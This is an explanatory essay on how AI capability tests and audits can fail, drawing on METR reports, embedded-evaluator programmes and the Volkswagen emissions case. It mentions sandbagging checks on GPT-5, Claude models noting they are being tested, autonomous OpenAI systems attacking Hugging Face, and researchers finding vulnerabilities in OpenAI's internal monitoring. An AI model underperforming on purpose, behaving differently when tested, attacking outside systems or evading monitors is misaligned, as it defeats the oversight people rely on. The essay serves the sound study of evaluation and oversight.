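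Companies also choose how to describe a result near a limit. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR read a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Like a Czech contract priced just below 20 million crowns, a figure just below 2 does not prove a motive. But Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true factor might exceed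 2, and its public wording gave readers less reason to suspect this.

### Scores that come out too low

A test can also miss a model's abilities if testers don't draw them out, for example by giving the model suitable tools and instructions. A hurried test understates what determined users will later get from the model. METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

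METR also measured this effect when it moved its tests to new software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old software to 6.0 in the new, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Of five models, only these two scored significantly higher in the old software.

A company that tests its own model for dangerous abilities benefits if its testers stop early, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether the model is weak or the testing ended too soon. Before the release of GPT-5, METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Because the checklist relies on the company's honesty, METR also had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance,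 which METR judged unlikely.

### Models that outgrow the test

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By 8 May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty had grown with each stronger model.

| Model | Time horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) | Top of range divided by bottom |
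|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 12 |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, a METR researcher, explained that the test was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. Suppose a safety framework required new safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours. The test would have shown that Opus 4.5 did not need them, because its whole range lies below 24 hours, but it could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 did.

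METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a test that could measure horizons ten times longer than today's longest would work for the best models for about a year.

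Longer tests cost more because METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. Tasks ten times as long would take 32,000 hours. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and was estimating the rest. Comparing models with people also stops being useful once models usually match or beat them, as Kinniment and colleagues found on coding and optimisation tasks.

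Some important abilities have no automatic score. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own staff judge them. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Staff judgements are slow to collect and hard to turn into a trend, but they are probably harder for developers to train for than an automatic score.

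A test can lose value in this way without anyone adapting to it, just as the $10,000 cash threshold lost value through inflation.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's case went further, because its cars behaved differently during the test. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in a September 2015 notice of violation that Volkswagen's software recognised this test from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test.

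In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid independent engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

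Regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and a recall that began in December 2014 did not solve the problem. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015. The EPA said that emissions were up to 40 times the limit and that about 482,000 American cars from model years 2009 to 2015 were affected. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory test had therefore failed for about six years. The engineers who exposed the failure measured the same cars in conditions that the maker had not prepared for. They were not looking for fraud and did not need to know that the software existed. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the road. The European Union added a road test to its approval of new car types from September 2017.

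In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. A test result is weaker evidence of what a model will do elsewhere if the model recognised the test.

### Private questions and public ones

Keeping the questions private prevents most contamination. METR, for example, needs hosting companies that will not store its data when it runs private tasks on openly available models. But secrecy doesn't stop developers from training on similar tasks, and it makes the tester's work harder to check.

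Unlike private tests, published ones let anyone test two rival models the same way, or repeat another tester's work and find mistakes in it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access to companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR keeps many tasks private but publishes its analysis code and results, which outsiders have used. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

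ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The second finding matters more for a safety framework, because a threshold applies to one model's result, not to the trend. Without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might also distort the trend.

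A tester can use both public and private questions. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 70% on private ones of equal difficulty, the gap suggests how much value the public score has lost. After retiring the private questions, the tester can publish them so that others can check the old results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private test questions can't reveal what a company leaves out, or what a model did before outsiders saw it. In July 2026, autonomous systems that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

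Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Some safety evidence is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so Anthropic wants outsiders to see it and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto those conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms differ.

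| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, employee-like | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

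Such limits have already affected what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions mattered. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't weigh it.

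The OpenAI programme also drew criticism for giving assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The lack of access to messages matters because private messages are part of the prosecutors' evidence in the Super Micro case. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but found that it gave less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

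METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, but Transluce discloses that OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and decides on each request for more access.

Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

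A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who hires an auditor. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

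### Monitoring after release

The closest AI equivalent of a road test is monitoring what models do in ordinary use. Companies can do this themselves, but their monitors may miss things. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found others at Anthropic earlier that year. Monitoring also detects a dangerous ability only once someone uses it, which may be too late if the ability is to help make a weapon.

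The West Virginia engineers could put their equipment in any Volkswagen without the company's permission. Outsiders can likewise test AI models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without company involvement. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that a company uses only internally.
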